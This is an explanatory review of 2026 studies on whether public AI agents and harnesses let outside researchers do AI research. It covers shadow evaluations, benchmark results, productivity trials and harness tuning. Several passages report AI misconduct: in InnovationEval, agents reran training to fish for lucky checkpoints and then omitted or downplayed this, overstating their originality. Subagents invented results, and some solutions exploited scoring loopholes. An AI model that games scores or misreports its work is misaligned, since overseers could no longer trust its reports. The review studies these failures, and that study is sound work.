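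Google offered AlphaEvolve, previously an internal harness, to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026. Outsiders could now compare it with ShinkaEvolve by running both on Gemini models with the same problems, prompts and budget. Both *CodeEvolve* and Gideoni et al. relied on AlphaEvolve's published scores instead. Until someone runs the comparison, it is unclear whether AlphaEvolve's lead on the harder problems comes from its search, its budget or the experts who prepared its experiments.

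## How much AI research can outsiders do with public agents?

Public agents can do most of the engineering in an AI research project, but they have mostly failed when outside researchers had them carry out a whole project alone. The evidence comes from a handful of tests in 2026, nearly all small. Anthropic's automated researchers and the open versions of AlphaEvolve were given a score to improve. In the hardest of the newer tests, the agent gets an open question and has to decide what would count as an answer.

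### Two shadow evaluations

No program can grade open-ended research, so some builders of research agents have sent the agents' papers to conferences. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a paper written by The AI Scientist, a research agent, passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. That is a low standard, and conference reviewing is also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a new committee would reject about half of the accepted papers.

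In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, which they call a *shadow evaluation*. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer, and writes its own paper on that question. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's paper as if they were conference reviewers.

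Kirgis and colleagues ran two of these evaluations, both based on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper, whose authors included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike what it received before.

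Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an independent harness. It had a Linux machine, access to the web, processors for experiments and $3,000 of model use. It could start subagents, consult a reviewer subagent that saw only the finished paper, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline from five days to six because both agents had finished with drafts that their own reviewers still rated below acceptance. They also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite, but otherwise left the research to the agents.

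The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty setups on rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced full papers. This surprised most of the project's collaborators, since 9 of 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The papers did contain some interesting minor findings. For example, training a model only on the style of misaligned replies did not make it misbehave more broadly.

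The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Either could have biased them toward lower scores, but bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, which exceeds NeurIPS's nine-page limit and would have meant rejection without review. The agents' own reviewer also never accepted a draft.

A more serious limitation is the lack of a human comparison. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing power, so a skilled researcher given the same question and six days might also have failed.

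### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. The first was poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had begun with, but rejected them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. They tested their most ambitious ideas first, so giving up early left them with the weakest ones. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

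The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The AI reviews included many of the faults that the human experts found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments.

Neither agent started over, which Kirgis and colleagues count as a separate failure. The agent working on tables dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed.

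The other two failures were in managing the run. One agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget and the other about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time and had been told to use what was left. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. The agents also drifted from their instructions. Early in the run they acknowledged rules about how long to explore, but later they ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to compaction.

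The agents reported their results honestly in the final draft. Subagents had invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case before that draft.

### Would a better harness have changed the result?

Two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed before the experiment thought that limitations of the harness might explain a failed run. An outside expert later raised a similar objection, that a harness with firmer constraints would solve some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story.

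To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its native harness, with the same time and money. If the agent stopped early, an outer loop restarted it with a new review of its draft. This agent found and used a suitable real dataset, whereas the earlier ones had relied almost entirely on artificial examples. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began to scale up a promising method.

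Kirgis and colleagues make two further arguments. The agents could already start over by handing the question to a subagent with an empty context window, but they rarely did. And although the OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in one run and five in the other, the papers were similarly poor.

These arguments answer only part of the objection. The repeat covered only one project and changed the model as well as the harness. It reused nearly all of the original instructions, so it can rule out a defect specific to OpenClaw but not a flaw in the instructions. Kirgis and colleagues also spent less time preparing Codex than they had spent preparing OpenClaw.

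Some of the failures look easy to prevent with ordinary code. For example, the agents were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, but a subagent could waive the rule by judging the exploration sufficient. A harness could enforce the 48-hour minimum, count the pages and ration the budget by day. These checks might not have made the papers much better, though, because an agent that dismisses good ideas after weak experiments could keep doing so with more time.

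Kirgis and colleagues also tried to improve the harness after their pilot runs by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs and asking it to prevent the same failures. It made broad changes, some based on a single observation, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems. Increasing the agents' reasoning helped more. In the pilots, which ran without this increase, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers.

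Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), call the findings tentative and plan to repeat the test with more papers, newer models and better harnesses. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon become self-sustaining, which they acknowledge could have affected how they designed and interpreted the experiment.

### ResearchGym and the one run that beat a published method

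*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) kept automatic scoring but required the agent to invent a new method. It used five papers that had received special recognition at leading conferences in 2025, on subjects such as reinforcement learning and searching for images with text. It removed each paper's own method from the code and left the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper had beaten. The agent had to beat those older methods using one graphics processor, 12 to 24 hours, and $10 to $20 of model use.

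An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the older methods in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and on average produced valid results for only about a quarter of the tasks' datasets and settings. Performance stopped improving after about nine hours. Several of its failures resemble those in the shadow evaluations, including impatience, poor time management and overconfidence in weak hypotheses.

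The one successful run also beat the published solution from a paper on explaining time-series predictions. The agent could therefore do work at the level of a strong conference paper, but very unreliably. Its true success rate is uncertain, since the 95% interval for one success in 15 runs is from under 1% to about 32%.

At these prices, a research group could try more often. If every run had a one-in-15 chance of success, ten independent runs would succeed at least once about half the time, for $100 to $200 of model use. But all three runs failed on each of the other four tasks, so repetition might help only on some problems.

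Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested two native harnesses, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, and found a similar gap between what the agents could do occasionally and what they did reliably. This suggests that the GPT-5 agent's poor record wasn't due only to its home-made harness. The models are now about a year old, and newer ones might succeed more often.

### InnovationEval and the rediscovery of a training method

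More processor time does not necessarily help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which agents try to match a recent advance in post-training, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, about 40 times the training time of a typical small run in Anthropic's August study, to invent a technique that beat a strong existing method.

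Owen and Bye express each result as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%. But its technique slowed training considerably, and part of the gain came from repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. When Owen and Bye excluded that part and compared the methods at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

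Both agents' reports were misleading. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's report omitted its repeated runs. Both agents presented their techniques as more original than they were. A researcher who delegated such a project would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

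Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper, and Fable 5 was given its full text in a separate run. None of the three matched the original result. Turning a known idea into a working method at this scale was therefore hard too, not just thinking of the idea. This qualifies the more favourable view of agents' engineering from the shadow evaluations.

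InnovationEval has so far used only one paper. Fable 5's result may also be a poor guide to what Anthropic's staff can do, because Anthropic has deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. If Epoch AI tested the restricted version, Anthropic's staff may have had a more capable one.

### How often agents produce new ideas

Agents can raise a score without inventing anything. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined the best of three solutions for each of 252 combinations of model and task in AI research and development. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the solutions, then people checked the ones it labelled novel and confirmed only three (1.2% of the total). Most of the 252 solutions combined established techniques. Solutions that departed from standard practice were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to contain a valid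 new method. The study did not apply the same test to human engineers' solutions, which might also consist mostly of known techniques, since those are often the quickest way to a better score.

Agents show similar weaknesses when they have more freedom. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges that gave agents 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success.

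*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much bigger trial, with 35 research laboratories and 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running Claude models. People chose the topics and set the budgets, while the agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. This contrasts with the misleading reports in InnovationEval, possibly because other agents in this trial could inspect the code and data.

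Outsiders can also run large experiments on research tasks with a clear score. The company Prime Intellect tested 18 models on speeding up the training of a small language model, with each run using eight H200 processors for up to eight days. OpenAI's published test on a related task used one H100 for less than a day. Kirgis and colleagues list Prime Intellect's experiment as one in which agents beat the human baseline.

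### How much faster outsiders work with agents

Most researchers direct an agent and use its work in their own projects, so autonomous tests don't measure their productivity. The best-known direct measurement is METR's randomised trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects and could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the programmers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

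The first trial's result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second trial, which grew to 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that programmers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), making them about 1.2 times as fast. New participants took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

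METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks AI helped with most.

The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. If the programmer submits only the first nine, the trial would show no benefit. Across all ten, AI would cut the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. It's also hard to record how long a task took when the programmer does something else while an agent runs.

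METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students and 71 other researchers. The survey avoids the problem of withheld tasks but relies on people's own estimates. About half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

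Speed and value differ because people spend part of the saved time on less important work. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for the pace of research.

Even the lower figures could be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change in value.

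No survey seems to have reported separately on AI safety researchers outside the companies. METR's own staff, whose work overlaps with theirs, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suspects its staff learned from its earlier trials to distrust their impressions, but their tasks may also differ from those of other respondents.

### Comparing outsiders with developers' staff on like terms

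Outsiders are not far behind on self-reported speed. METR's respondents estimated a threefold increase at about the same time as Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold increase in output. The staff also had the unreleased Mythos Preview, so the harness would account for only part of any lead. But the two surveys asked different questions of very different groups, and METR's figure covers engineers and founders as well as academics.

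OpenAI's November survey, which comes closer to measuring value, implies a gain of about 1.7 times. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 times that METR's respondents reported.

For work that agents do alone, success depends heavily on how well people have defined the task.

| Evidence | Task | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Staff requests worth four to eight hours of human work | The task and instructions | 35% succeeded without further help |
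| Nadgir and colleagues | Reproducing a paper's results with Codex | The paper and the initial set-up | No further help in 19 of 25 sessions |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | Beating older methods | The data, code and scoring program | 1 of 15 runs succeeded |
| Owen and Bye | Inventing a training method | A goal and an existing method to beat | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answering an open research question | The question and general guidance | Both papers rejected |

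The first two rows describe roughly the same kind of work, one inside a developer and one outside. Outsiders with a public harness can clearly delegate well-defined work. The rows don't show that outsiders do better, because reproducing a paper may be easier than a typical request at OpenAI and the measures of success differ.

The poor results in the last three rows are also consistent with what developers report. OpenAI's "research intern" works under human direction, and Anthropic's 76% success rate on "open-ended" tasks comes from Claude Code sessions in which a user can correct the agent, rather than from projects that run for days without a user. Neither company has published a shadow evaluation of its internal agents, so a direct comparison with public agents on open-ended research isn't possible.

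Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to Codex's public code. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. Applying the same method to independent projects such as OpenCode could show whether programmers outside OpenAI have made similar gains.

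Some of the failures could still be due to the public harnesses, since a harness can limit overspending, ignored instructions and unreported repeat runs. The locked plans and separate evaluator in Anthropic's August study, for example, would make selective reporting harder. A developer with better controls of this kind might get more usable work from the same model.

Agents' weak research judgement is harder to blame on public harnesses, because OpenAI's researchers complained about it in their own agents. A researcher who notices that an experiment is too small can tell the agent to run a larger one, whether they work inside OpenAI or use Claude Code or Codex outside it. The autonomous tests did not allow that kind of help.

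## How much could model access, computing budgets, tools and tuning explain?

Differences in model access, computing budgets, tools and tuning could explain a large gap between an AI developer's staff and outsiders, even if everyone used the same harness. On public benchmarks, moving to a company's next model has raised scores by less than 1 point to 15 points, and allowing five attempts instead of one has raised them by 1 to 20 points. Tuning a harness can add several points on the tasks used for tuning, but often adds little on new ones. None of these measurements come from inside an AI developer, so they indicate only how large each effect could be there.

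### What a newer model is worth

An AI developer's staff can use models before their release, and the company may never release some of them. One way to estimate the value of early access is to compare successive public models in the same harness. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores for such comparisons on two benchmarks. The models worked in mini-swe-agent on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, and in Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks.

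| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 89.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 89.9% |

An Anthropic employee who had Opus 5 while customers still had Opus 4.8 would have had a model that scored 15 points higher on DeepSWE, but less than 5 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added a point or less on each. Coding scores may not reflect improvements that matter for research, so GPT-6 Astra could still have been more than slightly better for OpenAI's researchers. This kind of lead normally ends when the company releases the model, but it can last longer if the public version is restricted, as Fable 5 is for frontier AI research.

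Using a stronger model can also improve results more than tuning the harness. When Kim and colleagues repeated their automated tuning three times, none of the resulting harnesses beat the larger model on the hard HotpotQA questions, regardless of how many attempts each harness got.

### An outside harness with an inside model

The clearest case of outsiders using a developer's unreleased model comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for more than 15 years. The conjecture is that if a polynomial's value always stays between 0 and 1 but varies enough within that range, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it, however many variables there are. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had shown that the conjecture, if true, would rule out exponential quantum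 speed-ups on yes-or-no questions about random data.

According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company ran its in-house research system on its own infrastructure with a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. PSI then had the system work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while doing so.

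PSI's harness was therefore good enough to produce a major result with an internal model, without Anthropic's internal harness. But the case doesn't show that PSI's harness was necessary. The same model might have found the proof in Claude Code, and PSI's system might have found it with a publicly available model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he doesn't know how much the harness contributed compared with the model.

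Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture wasn't among the problems that OpenAI's AI had solved a few weeks earlier, and assumes that OpenAI had tried it. If so, PSI succeeded where OpenAI had failed. PSI's harness could explain this, but it could equally be that Anthropic's model was better at this problem or that PSI spent longer on it. Lean also gave the system a more reliable check on its work than most AI research has.

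### What extra attempts add

A larger computing budget allows more attempts, but their value depends heavily on whether anyone can tell which attempt succeeded. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), using Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They gave each method five attempts per task. In some methods, the agent made the attempts separately or built each one on the last. In others, an agent rewrote the harness between attempts, either for all the tasks together or for each task individually.

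In one version of the experiment, the model could rely only on its own judgement. In the other, the benchmark's tests showed whether each attempt had worked, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across the three models.

| Use of the budget | Model's own judgement | Benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, for comparison | 68.2 | 67.6 |
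| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness rewritten for all tasks together | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Making five separate attempts raised the success rate by about 4 points when the model had to choose among its own answers and by 14 when the tests chose. The heavy spending of OpenAI's researchers could therefore give them a big advantage on problems with a reliable test, but a much smaller one where a person has to judge every result. Even with a test, the benefit was limited because the failures were concentrated in tasks that the models seldom solved. Five attempts solved 82% of the tasks, compared with the 99.6% expected if the attempts were independent and every task had the same 67.6% chance of success.

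The two rows for rewritten harnesses also bear on how much a secret harness is worth. At the same budget, rewriting the harness never beat the better of the two simpler methods on average. When the agent had the tests and rewrote one harness for all the tasks, a single attempt succeeded 69.7% of the time, about 2 percentage points more than with the original harness. Most of the apparent gain came from having five attempts. When a company reports a harness's success after many rounds of improvement, much of the gain could likewise come from repeated attempts.

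Letting a model use more tokens in a single attempt improves results less reliably. METR saw almost no change when it quadrupled Claude Code's token budget, but longer reasoning helped at least as much as a tuned harness on the hardest AppWorld tasks that Kim and colleagues tested.

### Time limits and machines

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes Simple Strands Agent, an open harness from Amazon. Terminal-Bench 2 limits how long an agent may run and how much memory it may use. When the team removed those limits, the harness's accuracy typically rose by 5–10%, according to Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*. This difference, with the same model and harness, was as large as many that other studies attribute to harnesses.

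Five tasks often timed out under the limits but usually succeeded without them. At least three involve machine-learning software, which can be slow to install and run. A time limit could therefore matter more for AI research than for ordinary programming.

Less visible details can have a similar effect. If several agents share one machine, they also share its network connection, so each spends longer downloading software and has less time left for the task. Delays and failed requests from the model provider also use up time. An outsider could therefore score lower than a developer even when both use the same model, harness and token budget.

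Developers and university groups probably differ most in the computing power they have for experiments, but the effect of this difference is the hardest to estimate. Agents in ResearchGym stopped improving after about nine hours, and 3,000 processor-hours weren't enough for Epoch AI's agents to match a recent training method. Neither result shows how success changes as the number of processors increases. Measuring that would require running the same agent on the same research problem with different amounts of hardware, and no such test seems to have been published.

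### What adding or removing tools does

A single tool tends to change scores by a few points. Zhang and colleagues cite a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard on which adding a search subagent, with everything else unchanged, raised models' scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to change the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also cite a test by the software company Vercel, in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. This suggests that more tools aren't always better, though on a small set of tasks a rise of that size could come from one or two more successes.

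Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed breakdown in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. They used an automated search to build a harness for GPT-5.4, starting from one that had only a command line. They then added each new part to the original harness separately and ran all 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks.

| Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% |
| Original plus memory | 75.3% |
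| Original plus tools | 73.0% |
| Original plus automatic checks and controls | 71.9% |
| Original plus new system prompt | 67.4% |
| All four | 77.0% |

The three useful parts added 11.1 points when tested separately, but all four parts together added only 7.3. Several of them made the agent recheck its work before finishing, so together they wasted steps on repeated checks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the original harness with only memory added solved 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the full version. The difference is three tasks, so chance may explain some of it.

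The memory consisted of 12 lessons from earlier runs, such as leaving a margin when a task sets a performance target. A developer has many more records of what went wrong before. But Lin and colleagues drew their lessons from the same 89 tasks on which they measured the benefit, so the 5.6-point gain probably overstates what such records would add on new work.

The value of a tool also depends on the model. Amazon Science reports that GPT models do worse without their preferred editing format, and that Grok 4.20 made fewer mistakes when its combined tool for viewing and editing files was split in two. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls helped them stop reasoning and test their ideas, whereas Gemini and Grok models made empty calls to reach 50. Similarly, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that planning kept the weakest model working long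 enough to attempt an edit, but shortened stronger models' runs because they did less checking afterwards.

The options available to a research agent may matter more than its tools. In Anthropic's August study, restricting the agents' training methods hurt performance far more than removing any part of the harness.

### What a developer's own tuning adds

xAI's Grok 4 is often used to illustrate how much a developer's own set-up can add. In figures collected by Zhang and colleagues, it solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the public harness SWE-agent and 72–75% in xAI's own harness. That 13-to-16-point difference is as large as the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on DeepSWE. But the published scores come from separate evaluations, so the difference may also reflect budgets, retries or testing conditions.

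Amazon's results suggest that outsiders can close most gaps of this kind. The team ran Simple Strands Agent five times per model on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2, with small changes to the prompts and tools for each model family. The scores that developers had published for their own models were within or below the harness's confidence intervals, except for GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Pro. Amazon has more engineers and computing power than most outsiders, but its code is open, so they can benefit from its tuning without repeating it.

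These results concern the harnesses developers use to produce benchmark scores, which may be simpler or more specialised than those their researchers use every day. The improvements also don't last indefinitely. Amazon's researchers observed that many improvements tuned to one model shrank, disappeared or became harmful with another, including newer versions from the same company.

### Automated tuning

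A company with a large budget could have agents do the tuning. In Lin and colleagues' search, GPT-5.4 attempted every Terminal-Bench 2 task at least twice per round. One agent read the logs and reported why each task had failed or succeeded. Another edited the harness and recorded which tasks it expected each edit to fix or break. The next round tested those predictions, and the system reversed edits that hadn't worked.

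Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for GPT-5.4 in Codex. The editing agent predicted about half of the tasks that its edits fixed, but only 11% of those that they broke.

The search chose the best of its harnesses using the same tasks that produced the final score, so 77.0% is likely to be too high. When Lin and colleagues moved the finished harness to SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of the tasks, compared with 75.2% for the original, a difference of two tasks out of 500. It also used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, the new harness raised the scores of five other model configurations by 2.3 to 10.1 points. Those runs show that the improvements weren't specific to one model, but they used the tasks on which the search had tuned the harness.

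Wang and colleagues used the same search method and found that the resulting harness's advantage did not carry over to tasks not used in the search.

### Why tuned harnesses do worse on new tasks

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided the gains from automated tuning into three parts. They first gave the original harness as much computing as the tuned one used, to measure how much of the gain came from the larger budget. They then removed shortcuts from the tuned harness, such as answers or rules that fitted only the benchmark. The resulting drop measured *overfitting*, improvement that depends on peculiarities of the tuning tasks. The remaining gain was the most that a better design could have contributed.

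In the 21 cases with a clear gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. In the most extreme case, the search was meant to improve a very small Qwen model's performance on simulated household tasks. It produced a 503-line program that completed every tuning task without calling the model.

The results varied by type of task. In a test of creative answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 37.9 points, about half of them from extra computing and none from detected shortcuts. On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain usually remained after adjusting for extra computing and detected shortcuts. But two of those harnesses, whose whole gain seemed to come from better design, did worse than the original harnesses on new tasks. Ding and colleagues' method can miss subtle shortcuts, so harnesses still need to be tested on new tasks.

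Even new tasks can be too similar to the old ones. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the formatting of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output. On 21 hard software tasks, one tuned harness's advantage over the original fell from 8.6 points to 3.8. A harness that Zhu and colleagues had tuned to withstand such changes kept 10.5 points of its 11.4-point advantage. The sample is small, but the first result shows how a harness can depend on details irrelevant to solving the problem.

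Overfitting a harness is a smaller problem for a company than for a benchmark. If a company's researchers repeatedly use the same cluster and file formats, a harness that depends on those details can be useful to them even if it is nearly useless to anyone else. An internal harness could improve their work in ways that outsiders couldn't reproduce even with the code.

### When tuning helps a strong agent

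Xia and colleagues got some of the gains to carry over. Their method compares successful and failed runs of the same task and writes short prompts that appear only in certain situations. For example, one prompt makes the agent compare its work with the task's requirements after its tests pass. The method discards prompts that appear too often or depend on the solution to the original task.

They tuned on 100 tasks and tested on two other benchmarks, using three models with two harnesses per benchmark. Scores rose in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain, because the individual results are uncertain. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score on DeepSWE rose from 73.2% to 76.4%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −2.4 to +8.8 points.

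A harness can repair failures and still lower the score, because it may also spoil runs that would have succeeded. Let *p* be the original success rate, *r* the share of failures that the new harness repairs, and *q* the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*.

The original DeepSWE harness solved 73.2% of the tasks with DeepSeek's model. With Xia and colleagues' method, it solved 49% of the tasks it had previously failed, but failed 13% of those it had previously solved. An older method, Meta-Harness, solved nearly as many of the previously failed tasks (47%) but failed 23% of the previously solved ones, so the score fell by 4.1 points, although it had risen by 2 points on the tuning tasks. Some tasks would switch between success and failure even if the same harness ran twice.

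If an agent already succeeds on 73.2% of tasks, a new harness that fixes half of the failures raises the success rate only if it breaks fewer than about 18% of the agent's successes. If the agent succeeds on 40% of tasks, the harness can break up to 75% of the successes before the rate falls. This helps to explain why automated tuning produces impressive results from a simple starting point but struggles to improve a good agent. Xia and colleagues report in *HarnessOpt-Bench* that a simple harness still performed worse than OpenCode after automated tuning, with the same model and tasks.

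Other evidence suggests that some lessons from tuning transfer to new tasks. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports gains on test suites that its search never used, and the strongest gains came from tuning on long tasks that required many tools. AI research involves such tasks, so a developer that tunes on its own research might gain more than coding benchmarks suggest.

### What tuning costs

Many outsiders can afford tuning. Xia and colleagues' method used 133 million tokens, not counting the 300 runs that supplied its examples. At GPT-5.4-mini's list prices ($0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written), those tokens would cost about $100 to $600. A frontier model would cost more.

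Searches that test every candidate harness on fresh runs are more expensive, but *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) cut the cost of one such search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 67–80% by choosing the most informative tasks for each test. A tuned harness can also be cheaper to run. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports that its automatically tuned harness cost an average of $0.23 per task, compared with $0.40 to $0.56 for human-designed harnesses using the same model.

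Tuning a harness on too few tasks can make it worse. When Xia and colleagues used 25 tasks instead of 100, the new harness scored 3.2 points below the original on DeepSWE. With 50 tasks it scored 2.4 points below, and with 75 it scored 1.2 points above. A developer with thousands of recorded research sessions would therefore have an advantage over a group with a few dozen.

An open harness has nevertheless scored very high on at least one difficult benchmark. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and Thomas) describes a harness from Prime Intellect that lets a model revise its own prompts, skills, memory and subagents during a run. The model works in a continuous Python session, where it can search its full history and start subagents with ordinary code. With Opus 5, Prime Agent scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, above the reported score for human experts.

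That score doesn't show how much the harness added to Opus 5, but Wang and colleagues found that ARC-AGI-3 suits this approach. With the same budget, an agent that rewrote its harness for each game did 80% better than one that kept trying with a fixed harness. They attribute the gain to the games' difficulty, unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback. Research is often difficult and unfamiliar too, but its feedback tends to be slower and less clear.

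### A two-by-two test

Separating the harness's effect from the model's requires running both models in both harnesses. Zhang and colleagues recommend this *two-by-two test* as the minimum for any claim about whether the harness or the model matters. Suppose a developer ran one on a set of research tasks and got these success rates, which are invented for illustration.

| | Public harness | Internal harness |
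|---|---|---|
| Public model | 30% | 36% |
| Internal model | 50% | 60% |

The internal harness adds 6 points with the public model and 10 with the internal one. The internal model adds 20 points in the public harness and 24 in the internal one. The full gap between outsiders and staff is 30 points, of which 20 come from changing only the model and 6 from changing only the harness. The remaining 4 appear only when both change:

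60 − 50 − 36 + 30 = 4.

Whether the combination has a special benefit depends partly on whether gains are measured in absolute or relative terms. In the example, the internal harness raises the number of solved tasks by a fifth with either model, so there is no extra benefit in relative terms. The 4 points arise because a fifth of 50 is 10, while a fifth of 30 is 6.

The combined effect can also be negative. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with public models, changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons.

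As in any same-model comparison, budgets, time limits, machines and access to data must be the same in every condition, and neither harness should have been tuned on the tasks.

The test also takes many runs. With 100 independent runs per cell, the 95% interval around the 4-point combined effect would extend about 19 points in each direction. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude zero would take roughly 2,200 runs per cell for this effect, and about 470 for the 6-point harness effect with the public model. Using the same tasks in every cell would reduce these numbers, but a convincing test on research projects that last several days would still be expensive.

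Only a developer, or someone with the developer's permission, can fill in all four cells. PSI could run a useful variation with its own harness in place of the internal one. It already has access to an unreleased model, which it could compare with a public one in both its own harness and Claude Code. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is now public, so PSI would need to use unsolved problems.
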